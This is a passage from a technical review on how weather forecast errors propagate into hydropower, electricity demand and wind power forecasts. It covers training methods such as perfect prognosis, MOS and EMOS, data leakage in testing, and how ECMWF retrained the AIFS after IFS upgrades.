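
Precipitation reaches a hydropower plant gradually and after a delay. Some soaks into the soil, some falls as snow, and the rest can take hours to weeks to flow to the dam. Much of next week's inflow may already be in the basin, so errors in the precipitation forecast affect only the part that has not yet fallen.

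A simple model of this storage is a leaking tank. If S is the water stored in the basin, P the rainfall and Q the outflow, then

dS/dt = P − Q, with Q = S/K

K is the average time that water stays in the basin, in days. If the forecast has r mm too much rain on one day, the predicted outflow at the end of that day is too high by r(1 − a) mm per day, where a = e^(−1/K). The error is then multiplied by a each day.

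The table shows this for a small, steep basin that drains quickly and a large one that drains slowly. Both examples assume that the rainfall forecast has an RMSE of 5 mm per day at every lead time and that the model starts with the correct amount of water in the basin.

| Outflow error (mm per day) | K = 2 days | K = 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Day 6, rainfall errors independent from day to day | 2.5 | 0.53 |
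| Day 6, same rainfall error every day | 4.8 | 1.3 |

On day 1, the outflow error in the slow basin is an eighth of that in the fast one. But it grows proportionally faster, because the slow basin accumulates the rainfall errors of several days. If the daily errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the outflow error roughly doubles by day 6. If the forecast is too wet every day, the outflow error grows more than fivefold. Removing a persistent bias from the rainfall forecast is therefore especially useful for a slow basin.

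Water from rainfall takes time to reach a dam. If it takes two days, the inflow on day 6 depends on rainfall forecasts only up to day 4.

Real basins respond less evenly than the tank. Dry soil can absorb most of a 20 mm rainfall, while saturated soil passes most of it on, so the same error in forecast rainfall causes a much larger error in forecast flow after a wet week. This fits the finding in *Evaluation of the impact of multi-source uncertainties* that the weather forecast matters most at high flows.

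In mountains, temperature errors can matter as much as rainfall errors. If the forecast is 2 °C too cold near freezing, the river model may treat rain as snow and store it when it actually runs off. A typical rule of thumb for spring is 4 mm of snowmelt per day for each degree above freezing, so the same 2 °C error changes the predicted melt by 8 mm a day.

### From inflow to hydropower

The power from falling water is

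power = η ρ g Q H

where η is the efficiency, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity, Q the flow through the turbines and H the height of the fall. One cubic metre per second falling 100 m at 90% efficiency produces 0.88 MW. A run-of-river plant, which has little storage, follows the flow until its turbines are full and spills the rest. An error in predicting a flood may therefore have no effect on its power forecast.

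Production from a hydropower plant with a large reservoir depends very little on the week's weather. Suppose the reservoir can hold 30 days of average inflow. If inflow is average for six days but the forecast is 20% too high, the predicted storage is too high by only 4% of capacity. The operator can usually still generate as planned, unless the reservoir is nearly full or empty.

The river forecast test in *AIFL* comes closest to isolating the weather's contribution. But it changed all the weather inputs at once, so it does not separate the effect of rainfall from that of temperature.

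It also used forecasts in place of the past weather, which removed most of the protection that storage provides. In the leaking tank example, if the 5 mm error also affected all the past rainfall, the outflow error in the slow basin would be 0.79 mm per day from the start, three times the day 1 value in the table. In the fast basin, the day 6 error would hardly change. The test therefore exaggerates the damage most for large, slow basins, where storage normally helps most.

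For Hydro-Québec, Bodnar and colleagues report that their model's mean absolute error for precipitation was 35% lower than that of the IFS up to three days ahead. They did not test inflow. Because most hours are dry, mean absolute error can be lower for a forecast that predicts too little rain overall, but a reservoir operator needs an accurate total. Inflow forecasts might therefore improve by much less than 35%.

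### The V-shaped response of demand

Electricity demand is usually lowest in mild weather. It rises in the cold as people heat buildings and in the heat as they cool them, so a graph of demand against temperature looks like a V with a flat bottom. *Multivariate Ensemble Forecast Framework for Demand Prediction of Anomalous Days* (2018) shows such a range of low demand at moderate temperatures. Many models therefore use degree days. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) explains that these measure how far the temperature is below a heating threshold or above a cooling threshold.

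The effect of a temperature error depends on where the day's temperature falls on the V-shaped demand curve. In the following example, demand rises by 1% for each degree below 15 °C and by 2% for each degree above 22 °C. The temperature errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

| True temperature | Demand RMSE, 1 °C error | Demand bias, 1 °C error | Demand RMSE, 2.5 °C error | Demand bias, 2.5 °C error |
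|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1.0% | 0 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 15 °C | 0.7% | +0.4% | 1.8% | +1.0% |
| 18.5 °C | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | +0.3% |
| 30 °C | 2.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |

At 18.5 °C, a small temperature error has no effect, but a larger one can make the model predict heating or cooling that people won't use. At 15 °C, the demand forecast is too high on average, because a temperature forecast that is too cold adds heating demand, while one that is too warm cannot reduce it below zero. This bias grows in proportion to the temperature error, whereas on a smooth demand curve it would grow with the square of the error.

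The V is lopsided in Great Britain, where demand rises more steeply in the cold than in the heat. Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*, describe two variables that the system operator, National Grid, uses to represent the response. One is effective temperature:

TEₜ = ½ TOₜ + ½ TEₜ₋₁

TOₜ is the average temperature over the last four hours, and TEₜ₋₁ is the previous day's effective temperature. The smoothing reflects how people react gradually to changes in the weather. It also damps forecast errors, as a river basin does. A 2 °C error on one day changes that day's effective temperature by 1 °C, the next day's by 0.5 °C, and so on, which is the same decay as in the leaking tank with K = 1.4 days.

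The other variable is the cooling power of the wind. It equals √W × (18.3 − TO) when TO is below 18.3 °C and zero when TO is higher, where W is the wind speed in m/s. When TO is 8.3 °C, forecasting a wind of 4 m/s instead of 9 m/s lowers the cooling power from 30 to 20. Above 18.3 °C, the same wind error has no effect.

### Demand forecasts with observed and forecast weather

*Using weather ensemble predictions in electricity demand forecasting* (2000; journal version 2003), by Taylor and Buizza, introduced ensembles into demand forecasts up to ten days ahead. They ran a demand model on each of the 51 members of ECMWF's ensemble. The average of the 51 demand forecasts was more accurate than a demand forecast based on conventional single-valued weather forecasts.

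Ludwig and colleagues updated the method and measured how much the weather forecast contributes to the error. They predicted midday demand in Great Britain in 2017 from temperature, wind and cloud, using a model trained on the previous 11 years. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of demand. The observed weather comes from ECMWF's reanalysis, and the corrected ensemble is the raw ensemble statistically adjusted using past errors.

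| Days ahead | Observed weather | Corrected ensemble | Raw ensemble | No weather data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.53% | 5.01% | 5.49% | 6.71% |
| 2 | 4.54% | 5.17% | 5.46% | 6.75% |
| 3 | 4.44% | 5.05% | 5.51% | 6.85% |
| 4 | 4.56% | 5.17% | 5.44% | 6.91% |
| 5 | 4.50% | 5.13% | 5.30% | 6.89% |
| 6 | 4.42% | 5.30% | 5.32% | 6.87% |

With the corrected ensemble, the error grew by only 6% between day 1 and day 6. It could not grow much because a model with no weather data (last column) still came within 7% of the true demand on average. That model used the day of the week, the season, public holidays and recent demand. If a weather forecast is useless, a model that gives it no weight need not have a larger error than this.

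Errors in the corrected weather forecast accounted for 18% of the mean squared error on day 1 and 30% on day 6. Their contribution is the squared RMSE with forecast weather minus the squared RMSE with observed weather.

For the raw ensemble, the share was about 33% on both days. The raw temperature forecasts were biased from the start. The correction helped much more on day 1 than on day 6, when more of the error probably came from misplaced weather systems.

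Differences of about 0.1 percentage points in the table are probably noise, because the column for observed weather varies by that much even though its data are equally good at every lead time. The results cover only midday in one year. Solar panels on homes and small sites reduce the demand that National Grid measures, so some of the 4.5% error with observed weather may come from sunshine rather than from people's use of electricity.

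Ludwig and colleagues report that weather data improved the CRPS by up to 40%. They divided the improvement by the score of the model with weather data. Dividing by the score of the model without weather data, as is normal for skill scores, gives 29%.

### Demand in other places

Lead time matters even less for small areas. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* found that the accuracy of temperature forecasts fell by more than 80% between one and four days ahead, but the errors in local demand forecasts hardly changed. One method was more accurate three days ahead than one or two days ahead. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* describes a study of ten buildings in which forecast temperatures gave smaller errors than actual temperatures at the longer lead times. This can happen by chance, or when the weather error and the model's own error partly cancel.

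The day-ahead demand forecasts of Germany's grid operators had a mean absolute error of 3.14% of average demand from 2016 to 2019, according to *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023). The operators tended to predict too little demand in the morning and evening. An error that recurs at the same hours suggests a problem in the demand model, so the operators could reduce it without better weather forecasts.

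Two studies of California seem to disagree about how much weather contributes to errors in demand forecasts. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) examined 113,376 hourly forecasts up to 48 hours ahead and found a correlation of only 0.16 between temperature and the size of the error. Above 30 °C, the average error was 3.4% larger. But Altalo and Smith (2004) found that weather was the main contributor to the state grid operator's forecast error at peak demand.

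Both can be right, because the correlation of 0.16 covers all hours and relates the demand error to the temperature itself, not to the error in the temperature forecast. During a heatwave, when demand rises steeply with temperature, an error in the temperature forecast can still be the main cause of the demand error, even if it contributes little to the annual average.

### Error growth in the four systems

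The measurements below come from different years and places and use different error scores, so they show each system's typical pattern but do not support an exact ranking.

| System | Main weather variables | Shape of the response | Measured error growth | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Sunlight, which depends on cloud | Nearly proportional | Hourly sunlight at seven US stations: 21% from day 1 to day 6. Belgium's total output: 110% from day ahead to week ahead | Recent single-site power errors for days 3 to 6 |
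| Wind power | Wind speed at turbine height | Steep up to rated power, then flat, then zero in storms | Italy's total output: 3.5-fold from day 1 to day 15 | Errors as a share of capacity for days 3 to 6 |
| Hydropower | Rainfall, and temperature where there is snow | Delayed and smoothed by storage, flat once the turbines are full | River flow: median score down from 0.663 with one-day weather forecasts to 0.215 with ten-day ones, which exaggerates the loss | Inflow errors by lead time, with rainfall's share separated |
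| Electricity demand | Temperature | V-shaped with a flat bottom | Great Britain at midday: 6% from day 1 to day 6. Local networks: almost none up to day 4 | Growth during heatwaves and cold spells |

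## Training a downstream model on weather forecasts

Developers fit a downstream model to past weather and past output. The past weather can come from observations or from old forecasts. This choice affects how strongly the model reacts to a forecast for six days ahead, and whether tests show its real errors.

### Perfect prognosis and model output statistics

Perfect prognosis trains a model on observed or reanalysed weather and then runs it on forecasts. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Perfect prognostic*, the name comes from treating the forecasts as if they were perfect. Model output statistics (MOS) trains the model on archived forecasts with the same lead time as those it will later use. To train a day 6 demand model, for example, MOS would pair each past day's demand with the weather forecast for that day issued six days earlier.

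Perfect prognosis is older than operational computer forecasts. *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020) describes a 1948 study in which William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of pressure at an altitude of about 3 km. With observed maps, the method picked the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time and clearly beat the official forecaster. With maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right only about a quarter of the time and did worse than the official forecaster. Klein concluded that the method would not realise its value until the forecast maps were much better.

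Bob Glahn, who joined the bureau in 1958, wanted to fit the equations to forecasts instead. Weather models were changing too fast for anyone to collect a long enough archive, so Glahn's group built a small model of its own and saved its forecasts. In June 1968 the group began sending out the first MOS product, wind forecasts for 105 stations in the eastern United States. Dallavalle (2020) credits a 1972 paper by Glahn and Dale Lowry with defining the method.

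| | Perfect prognosis | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Observed or reanalysed weather | Archived forecasts with matching lead time |
| Data needed | Any long weather record, often decades | Several years of forecasts, ideally from one unchanged model |
| Bias in the weather forecast | Passes into the output | Corrected, if it stays the same |
| Loss of skill with lead time | Ignored | Learned from the archive |
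| After a weather-model upgrade | Still valid, and benefits from better forecasts | May need refitting |

A MOS equation typically has 10 to 20 inputs, according to Kalnay's *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*. To get enough data, the US weather service pools the stations within each of a few fairly uniform regions. It fits separate equations for the cool and warm halves of the year, which halves the data for each. As lead time grows, the MOS forecast moves towards climatology. Perfect prognosis lacks this safeguard, which is why, according to Kalnay, forecasters have used it little except at very short lead times.

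Kalnay also suggests combining the methods. One regression predicts the reanalysis from the forecast, and another predicts local conditions from the reanalysis. Only the first regression depends on the lead time and the version of the weather model, so the second can use decades of data. Danner and de Meer similarly divided their solar forecasts, leaving the weather model's sunshine bias for a separate correction so that either part could be updated alone. They did not apply such a correction in their tests.

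### Tests that use information from the future

Testing a downstream model with observed weather leaves out the error passed on from the forecast. At Danner and de Meer's two solar sites, this would have hidden error increases of 11% and 68% even one day ahead, and the increase is likely to be larger at six days.

Testing with archived forecasts can also be misleading. Some archives form a continuous series by joining the first few hours of each run. If runs start every six hours, the value for 15:00 on 17 June comes from the run that started at 12:00 that day. A real six-day forecast for that time would have started on 11 June, so the archived value uses six days of observations that did not yet exist on 11 June.

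In the earlier example of regional electricity demand, the total error was 1.7% with one-day weather forecasts and 2.7% with six-day ones. A test on a stitched archive would give an error of 1.7% or less, even if the model were meant for day 6. A model trained on the same archive also gives the forecast too much weight, so its predictions respond too strongly to real six-day forecasts.

To prevent this, the archive needs a start time, a valid time and a release time for every value. The developer can then select the newest run that was available at the time of each past decision. The same rule applies to other inputs. A solar model can use the previous day's output to forecast tomorrow's, but for day 6 the latest measured output is nearly a week older than the day being forecast.

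Information can also leak when developers split the data at random into training and test sets. The five-day and six-day forecasts for one afternoon have the same outcome, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a flexible model can partly memorise that outcome. *SwAIther-Precip* (Assouline, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study of rainfall forecasts for Switzerland, avoided this by keeping all forecasts for the same time in the same set.

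The study used six days of each week for training and the seventh for testing. Neighbouring days often have similar weather, which could make this test too easy, but checks showed that this was not a significant problem. Scores differed from year to year, which the study attributes to real differences in the weather and the data. Testing on a whole later year is therefore closer to what a user will experience.

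### The best weight on a forecast

Suppose a forecast is for 10 K below normal. The best estimate is usually less extreme, because some of the predicted anomaly is error. To find the right reduction, multiply every forecast anomaly by a weight w. With a correlation of r and standard deviations of σₚ for the forecast and σₒ for the observed anomalies, the error identity becomes

MSE = σₒ² + w²σₚ² − 2w r σₚσₒ

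The MSE is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

2wσₚ² − 2r σₚσₒ = 0, so w = r σₒ / σₚ

This weight gives the minimum RMSE stated earlier, σₒ√(1 − r²).

Haiden's figures for day 5 temperature forecasts in Siberia give a best weight of 0.76 × 7.07/6.55 = 0.82, so a forecast of 10 K below normal becomes 8.2 K below normal. Applying this weight lowers the RMSE only from 4.74 K to about 4.6 K.

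The gain is small because the weight reduces the MSE by (σₚ − rσₒ)², which here is 1.4 K² out of 22.5 K². This lowers the RMSE by only 3%, half the reduction calculated earlier for full-sized anomalies, because the IFS's anomalies were already somewhat smaller than the real ones.

The gain is larger when the correlation is lower. The next table keeps Siberia's standard deviations and changes only the correlation.

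| Correlation | RMSE of unweighted forecast (K) | Best weight | RMSE with best weight (K) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.09 | 0.97 | 3.08 | Under 1% |
| 0.76 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 4.59 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 6.11 | 0.65 | 5.66 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 7.47 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 13% |
| 0 | 9.64 | 0 | 7.07 | 27% |

A weight fitted to too little data can make the forecast worse. Estimating a weight and a bias from n independent forecasts raises the MSE of new forecasts by a fraction of about 2/n. In the Siberian case, a perfect weight lowers the MSE by about 6%, so if there is no bias to remove, it takes about 30 independent forecasts to offset the error added by fitting. This requires more than 30 days of data, because errors on neighbouring days are often similar.

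A downstream model fitted to forecasts applies the weight automatically. If demand rises by 1% for each kelvin of real cooling, a linear model trained on these day 5 forecasts will learn a response of about 0.82% per kelvin. A perfect-prognosis model will learn 1% per kelvin, which is too strong a response to these forecasts. However, the weighted forecasts have a standard deviation of only 5.4 K, so they underpredict the most severe cold.

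### Input errors and fitted coefficients

Two sets of inputs with the same RMSE can lead to different coefficients, depending on whether the input error is independent of the true weather or of the forecast.

Let x be the true temperature anomaly, p the value the model receives, and e an error that averages zero. The output y is proportional to the true anomaly, y = ax, and regressing y on p gives a slope of cov(y, p)/var(p).

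If the error is independent of the truth, then p = x + e. A thermometer with random noise is an example. The noise makes p more variable than x, and the slope becomes

a σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₑ²)

If the true values have a standard deviation of 5 K and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 K, the fitted slope is 25/31.25 = 0.8 times the true slope. More data won't fix this, because every new measurement has the same kind of noise.

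If the error is independent of the forecast, then x = p + e. This happens when the forecast is the best estimate from the available information, so nothing in it helps to predict its error. The covariance of x and p then equals the variance of p, so the fitted slope is a, the correct value. The input error of 2.5 K still makes the output predictions less accurate.

Most forecasts from physical models fall between these cases. If the error in the Siberian forecasts were independent of the truth, the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies would be greater than the 7.07 K of the real ones. If the error were independent of the forecast, it would be 0.76 × 7.07 = 5.4 K. The actual value is 6.55 K, between these two limits.

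A weakened coefficient is right for predicting from forecasts of the same quality as those used in training, but too weak for forecasts with shorter lead times or from a better weather model. It also underestimates how strongly demand responds to temperature. Perfect prognosis can produce weakened coefficients too, if the training data come from a noisy instrument or a station some distance away.

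If the response is curved, even an error independent of the forecast changes what the model learns. The idealised turbine from earlier reaches full output at 12 m/s. When the forecast is 12 m/s and the true wind scatters evenly around it by 1.2 m/s, average output is 89% of capacity. With a scatter of 2.4 m/s, it is 81%. A model trained on these forecasts would learn a flatter power curve than the manufacturer's, and flatter at day 6 than at day 1.

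### One model or several

The best response to a forecast changes with lead time. Developers can fit a separate model for each lead time, fit one model with lead time as an input, or pool all lead times without distinguishing them. Glahn's group came close to pooling with its first wind equations. It had only a few months of data, so it fitted the equations to observations at 12:00 UTC and applied them to every lead time.

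Pooling can make short-range forecasts worse than leaving them uncorrected. The next table uses the wind errors at 850 hPa from *Learning to Advect*. It assumes that the forecasts are unbiased and have realistic anomalies, in which case the best weight equals the correlation. With equal amounts of data from days 1 and 6, the best single weight is the average of the two correlations, 0.83.

| Wind RMSE (m/s) | Day 1 | Day 6 |
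|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.64 | 4.51 |
| Separate weights (0.96 and 0.70) | 1.62 | 4.16 |
| Pooled weight (0.83) | 1.79 | 4.23 |

Adding lead time to a linear regression as one more term would not solve this, because it would only raise or lower all forecasts for a given lead time by the same amount. The regression must also include the product of lead time and forecast wind, so that the weight on forecast wind can change with lead time. Decision trees and neural networks can learn such combinations, but how the model uses lead time still matters. Assouline and colleagues found in early tests that using lead time to rescale and shift the inputs worked better than supplying it as an extra input.

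*Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Mihalina, 2026) compares several training methods for correcting ECMWF temperature forecasts up to five days ahead. The comparison used 122 stations in five European countries, with 2018 as the test year. The table gives results for networks trained with the standard loss function.

| Method | RMSE on training data (K) | RMSE in 2018 (K) |
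|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ensemble | 2.06 | 2.08 |
| One network, lead time as an input | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| Separate network for each of 20 lead times | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Separate network for each station | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| New network each day, trained on the latest 40 days | 1.74 | 1.96 |

The separate networks for each lead time fitted their training data best but did worse than the shared network on new data, a sign of overfitting. Each was trained on only about one-twentieth of the data. The difference of 0.05 K is small, and the networks also differed slightly in design.

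Assouline and colleagues found that whether a network shared across lead times did better than a separate network for each one depended on the lead time. They corrected AIFS rainfall forecasts for 24 lead times, from six hours to six days, and trained separate networks for three of them. At six hours, the separate network was better at predicting where it would rain. At three days, the two approaches did about equally well. At six days, the best shared network had an 11% lower squared error in wet areas, but its advantage in predicting where it would rain could have been due to chance. Forecasts six days ahead are only weakly related to what happens, so the shared network probably benefited from also training on shorter lead times, where the relationship is clearer.

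*Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) reports instead that joint training tended to help only at the middle lead times. One proposed explanation is that these lead times lie at the centre of the training data. Another is that the earliest and latest forecasts need such different corrections that specialised models do better.

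A shared model with lead time as an input is therefore a sensible starting point, particularly for days 4 to 6, but an average score over all lead times could hide worse performance on day 1. Time of day should be a separate input. If every run starts at midnight, a lead time of 36 hours always falls at noon, so the effect of lead time cannot be separated from that of time of day. Adding runs that start at other hours would pair the same lead time with different times of day.

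### How upgrades change the inputs

An upgrade that improves weather forecasts can make a downstream model less accurate. Suppose a weather model is 1 K too warm on winter nights, and a demand model has learned to correct for this bias. If an upgrade removes the bias, the demand model will still subtract 1 K. If demand rises 1% for each 1 K drop in temperature, the demand forecasts will then be 1% too high.

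A change in bias usually matters more than a change in the best weight. If an upgrade raised the correlation for Siberia from 0.76 to 0.80 with the same standard deviations, the best weight would rise from 0.82 to 0.86. Keeping the old weight would add 0.08 K² to the MSE, while an uncorrected bias of 1 K would add 1 K². So the average error at each lead time is the first thing to check after an upgrade.

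### The AIFS and soil moisture

The AIFS is a well-documented example because it is a kind of downstream model and starts every forecast from ECMWF's analysis. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes its training in two stages, first on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2022.

The version that became operational in February 2025 was the first to include soil moisture. It performed well at first but later began producing rain at isolated grid points far from any weather system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* mentions one such point in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. Rain could accumulate there day after day under high pressure and clear skies. The false rain was commonly 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach about 25 mm, and did not appear in every run.

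Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, gives two causes. A new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture in the starting data, and the AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. Rain makes soil wet, so the two go together in past data, and the model had partly learned to treat wet soil as a sign of coming rain.

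ECMWF made an emergency fix to the IFS soil moisture on 14 May 2025. It also retrained the AIFS, giving soil moisture one hundredth of its previous weight in the training score. The new version went into operation on 31 July 2025, according to ECMWF's notice, and no longer produced the false rain.

Its overall skill was about the same as before, which suggests that average scores would barely have revealed the fault. Developers of other downstream models can look for such links by changing one input at a time, within the range an upgrade might cause, and checking whether the output still makes sense.

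### Retraining the AIFS for Cycle 50r1

ECMWF prepared the AIFS in advance for the next major upgrade, IFS Cycle 50r1. The new cycle changed the links between ocean and atmosphere and the treatment of sea ice and snow, and the existing AIFS versions did worse when they started from its analyses. ECMWF therefore upgraded the IFS and AIFS on the same day, 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

Chantry and colleagues had only five months of prototype data from the new cycle. They first tried a final training step on these data alone, but the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new conditions, depending on how fast they let it change. Mixing the new data with the older operational analyses worked better.

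The retrained model's errors in 2 m temperature were still up to 30% larger in the Arctic than those of the old version. Chantry and colleagues attribute this to the new treatment of snow on sea ice, which changed near-surface temperatures in a way the model had not fully learned.

The 30% compares the new AIFS, started from and scored against the new analysis, with the old AIFS, started from and scored against the old one. Because both the inputs and the analysis used for scoring changed, the figure does not measure the harm done by retraining. When both versions started from the new analysis, the retrained one was better, and the losses were less evident against observations. Chantry and colleagues expect further gains from more data covering more of the year.

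### Reforecasts and retraining

A weather centre can solve the data problem by running its new model on past dates. These reforecasts give users a long archive with the same biases as the current forecasts, but they take a lot of computing. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) proposes a method that needs less computing. It reuses the old archive and calculates how the change in the model should alter the correction. In an idealised test, the result almost matched that of a full set of reforecasts up to four days ahead. The method requires access to the model's equations, so it suits weather centres better than most users.

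Reforecasts take much less computing time with machine-learning models. Moldovan and colleagues report that a ten-day AIFS forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, so two runs a day for a year would take about 30 hours. Assouline and colleagues used AIFS to produce their own archive of forecasts for 2019 to 2023.

Such an archive can leak information too. The AIFS had already trained on analyses up to 2022, so its forecasts for four of those five years may be better than its forecasts of new weather. A correction fitted to them might then rely too heavily on the AIFS. The size of this effect is unclear, but the safest test uses only dates after the weather model's training data end. For the AIFS ensemble released in May 2026, that means 2025 onwards.

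Without reforecasts, a user has to retrain on whatever forecasts are available. ECMWF advised users to assess the new AIFS ensemble only with test data from 14 April 2026 onwards, which gave them four weeks of data before the upgrade. If the errors at some lead time have a standard deviation of 3 K and are independent from day to day, their average over 28 days has a standard error of 3/√28, or about 0.6 K. Four weeks of data can therefore be enough to detect a new bias of 1 or 2 K, but too little to refit a whole model.

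Another option is to update the correction after every new observation and give recent data more weight. Kalnay describes a test of one such method, the Kalman filter, on one-day temperature forecasts for eight US stations in July and August 1997. The filter needed only a few days to settle and reduced the RMSE of the raw forecasts from 5.36 K to 3.07 K. MOS, which had several years of training data and more inputs, had an RMSE of 2.29 K. Baran and Mihalina's networks were also less accurate when trained on 40 days of data than on a full year.

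Frequent updating is therefore most useful just after an upgrade, when the old archive no longer matches the new forecasts. But it adapts to those forecasts more slowly at longer lead times, because nobody can score the upgraded weather model's first six-day forecast until six days after it is issued.

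## Probability forecasts and decisions several days ahead

A grid operator can't tell from a forecast of 40% of capacity for next Tuesday how likely output is to fall below 10%. An ensemble can provide that probability, because each member is a possible weather outcome. The user first has to convert the members into forecasts of power or demand, then check that their spread is realistic.

### Running each member through the model

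The user runs the downstream model once for each ensemble member. The average of the results is the best single forecast, and the share of results below a threshold estimates the chance that the outcome will fall below it. The table shows this calculation for five members and the idealised turbine from earlier.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
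| Wind (m/s) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Power (% of capacity) | 7 | 20 | 42 | 77 | 100 | 49 |

Converting the average wind of 9 m/s to power gives 42% of capacity, 7 points below the members' average power, because the power curve gets steeper as wind speed rises over most of this range. This single figure also doesn't show that two of the five members give 20% or less.

The median is safer than the average in this case. The idealised turbine never produces less when the wind rises, so the member with the middle wind speed also has the middle power. This shortcut fails for a turbine that shuts down in storms, and for electricity demand. Suppose half the members forecast 25 °C for the afternoon and the other half forecast 12 °C behind a cold front. With the V-shaped response used earlier, demand is 6% above its minimum at 25 °C and 3% above it at 12 °C, but the average temperature of 18.5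 °C would imply no heating or cooling.

Each ensemble member should keep its own values for all variables, places and hours, because the total output of 20 wind farms, or of one farm over three days, depends on the combination of winds across those farms or hours. Many statistical corrections adjust each place and hour separately and lose these links. Ensemble copula coupling restores them by putting the corrected values back in the members' original rank order, so the member with the strongest raw wind at a given place and hour also gets the strongest corrected wind.

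The results still leave out the downstream model's own error, so their range is too narrow even if the weather ensemble is perfect. Users can add that error to each member's result or correct the final power forecast.

### Whether the spread matches the error

The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of its members. In a well-tuned ensemble, the average spread equals the RMSE of the ensemble mean, but this alone does not make the spread useful. Suppose a third of forecasts have a spread of 1 K, a third 2 K and a third 3 K. If the error is typically 2 K in all three groups, the averages match, but the spread does not help distinguish reliable forecasts from unreliable ones.

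ECMWF sorts its forecasts by spread into equally large groups and plots the average error in each group against the spread. If the two match in every group, the points lie on a diagonal line. Haiden and colleagues report that for 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature, the spread predicted the error only moderately well at day 1, and the points deviated clearly from the diagonal. At day 6, the spread captured most of the variation in error between places and days.

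A likely reason is that errors on the first day depend heavily on unknown faults in the analysis. By day 6, they depend more on how quickly the weather pattern amplifies those faults, which the ensemble calculates directly.

Haiden similarly found that, for 2 m temperature at day 5, the spread was a useful predictor of day-to-day changes in the RMSE over a large area. The error of a single forecast at a single place is much harder to predict. Even if the spread is exactly right and three times as large on Monday as on Tuesday, Monday's error will be smaller than Tuesday's about one time in five.

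Unlike the IFS ensemble, the AIFS ensemble creates its spread by adding random noise inside a neural network, with a different seed for each member, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. In Haiden's comparison, its spread for 2 m temperature matched the error more closely than the IFS ensemble's did. But ECMWF lists too much spread as a known issue for several variables, including 850 hPa temperature between days 2 and 8.

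Users without an ensemble can compare successive forecasts for the same hours. Kariniotakis and Pinson did this for a Danish wind farm, using the latest weather forecast and those issued 6, 12 and 18 hours earlier. They converted all four to power forecasts and calculated an index of how much these differed, as a percentage of capacity. The table shows how often the average error over the next 24 hours was unusually large.

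| Disagreement index | Error above its long-term average | Error above twice its long-term average |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5% | 1% | 0% |
| 2.5–5% | 13% | 1% |
| 5–10% | 42% | 4% |
| 10–15% | 65% | 8% |
| 15–20% | 78% | 18% |

The power curve explains part of this relationship. On a calm day all four forecasts predict almost no power, so both the disagreement and the error are small, however uncertain the wind is. The results date from the early 2000s and cover only forecasts for the next day.

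### Ensemble model output statistics

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the members with a smooth probability distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble. For wind speed, Kocsis and Baran use a normal distribution cut off at zero, with

μ = a + b² m and σ² = c² + d² S²

Here m is the mean of the members and S² is their variance. The location μ and the scale σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal distribution before the cut-off. Squaring b, c and d keeps those terms from becoming negative.

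The coefficients a and b² correct the bias and the size of the anomalies. c² adds uncertainty that is present every day, such as the mismatch between a station and a grid box, and d² rescales the ensemble variance. If the spread contains no information about the error, the fit should bring d close to zero.

Suppose the members average 8 m/s with a spread of 1 m/s, and the fit gives a = 1 m/s, b² = 0.75, c² = 1.25 m²/s² and d² = 1. The corrected distribution is centred on 7 m/s and has a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. The user finds the four coefficients by minimising the average CRPS of past forecasts with the same lead time.

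### The IFS and AIFS before and after correction

Kocsis and Baran tested how much of the IFS's advantage in 10 m wind remains after such a correction. They used 50 members from each ensemble, one run a day from 12:00 UTC, and lead times of 1 to 15 days. For each station and lead time, they refitted EMOS every day to the previous 60 days of data. The first 60 days were only for training, so the scores cover 13 September to 30 November 2025.

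| Lead time | CRPS of raw AIFS | CRPS of AIFS after EMOS, compared with IFS after EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–4 | About 4% worse than raw IFS | Significantly worse, by a shrinking margin |
| Days 5–12 | About 4% worse | Slightly better, but not significantly |
| Days 13–14 | About 4% worse | No significant difference |
| Day 15 | About 4% worse | Significantly worse |

For days 5 and 6, the correction therefore closes the gap. Most of the difference between the raw forecasts must have come from recurring local errors and too little spread, which past data can fix, rather than from better information about the coming weather.

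The raw forecasts of both ensembles had a worse CRPS than climatology at every lead time, even day 1. After correction, both were significantly better than climatology up to day 11. The raw scores included the full mismatch between forecast and station, whereas climatology had no such mismatch because it consisted of the latest 50 measurements at the same station. A poor raw score at a station is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is useless there.

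The corrected forecasts kept their skill longer for strong winds than for weak ones. At the 95th percentile, the wind speed that should be exceeded 5% of the time, they beat climatology by more than 30% at day 1 and still beat it significantly up to day 8. At the 5th percentile, EMOS beat climatology significantly only up to day 5.

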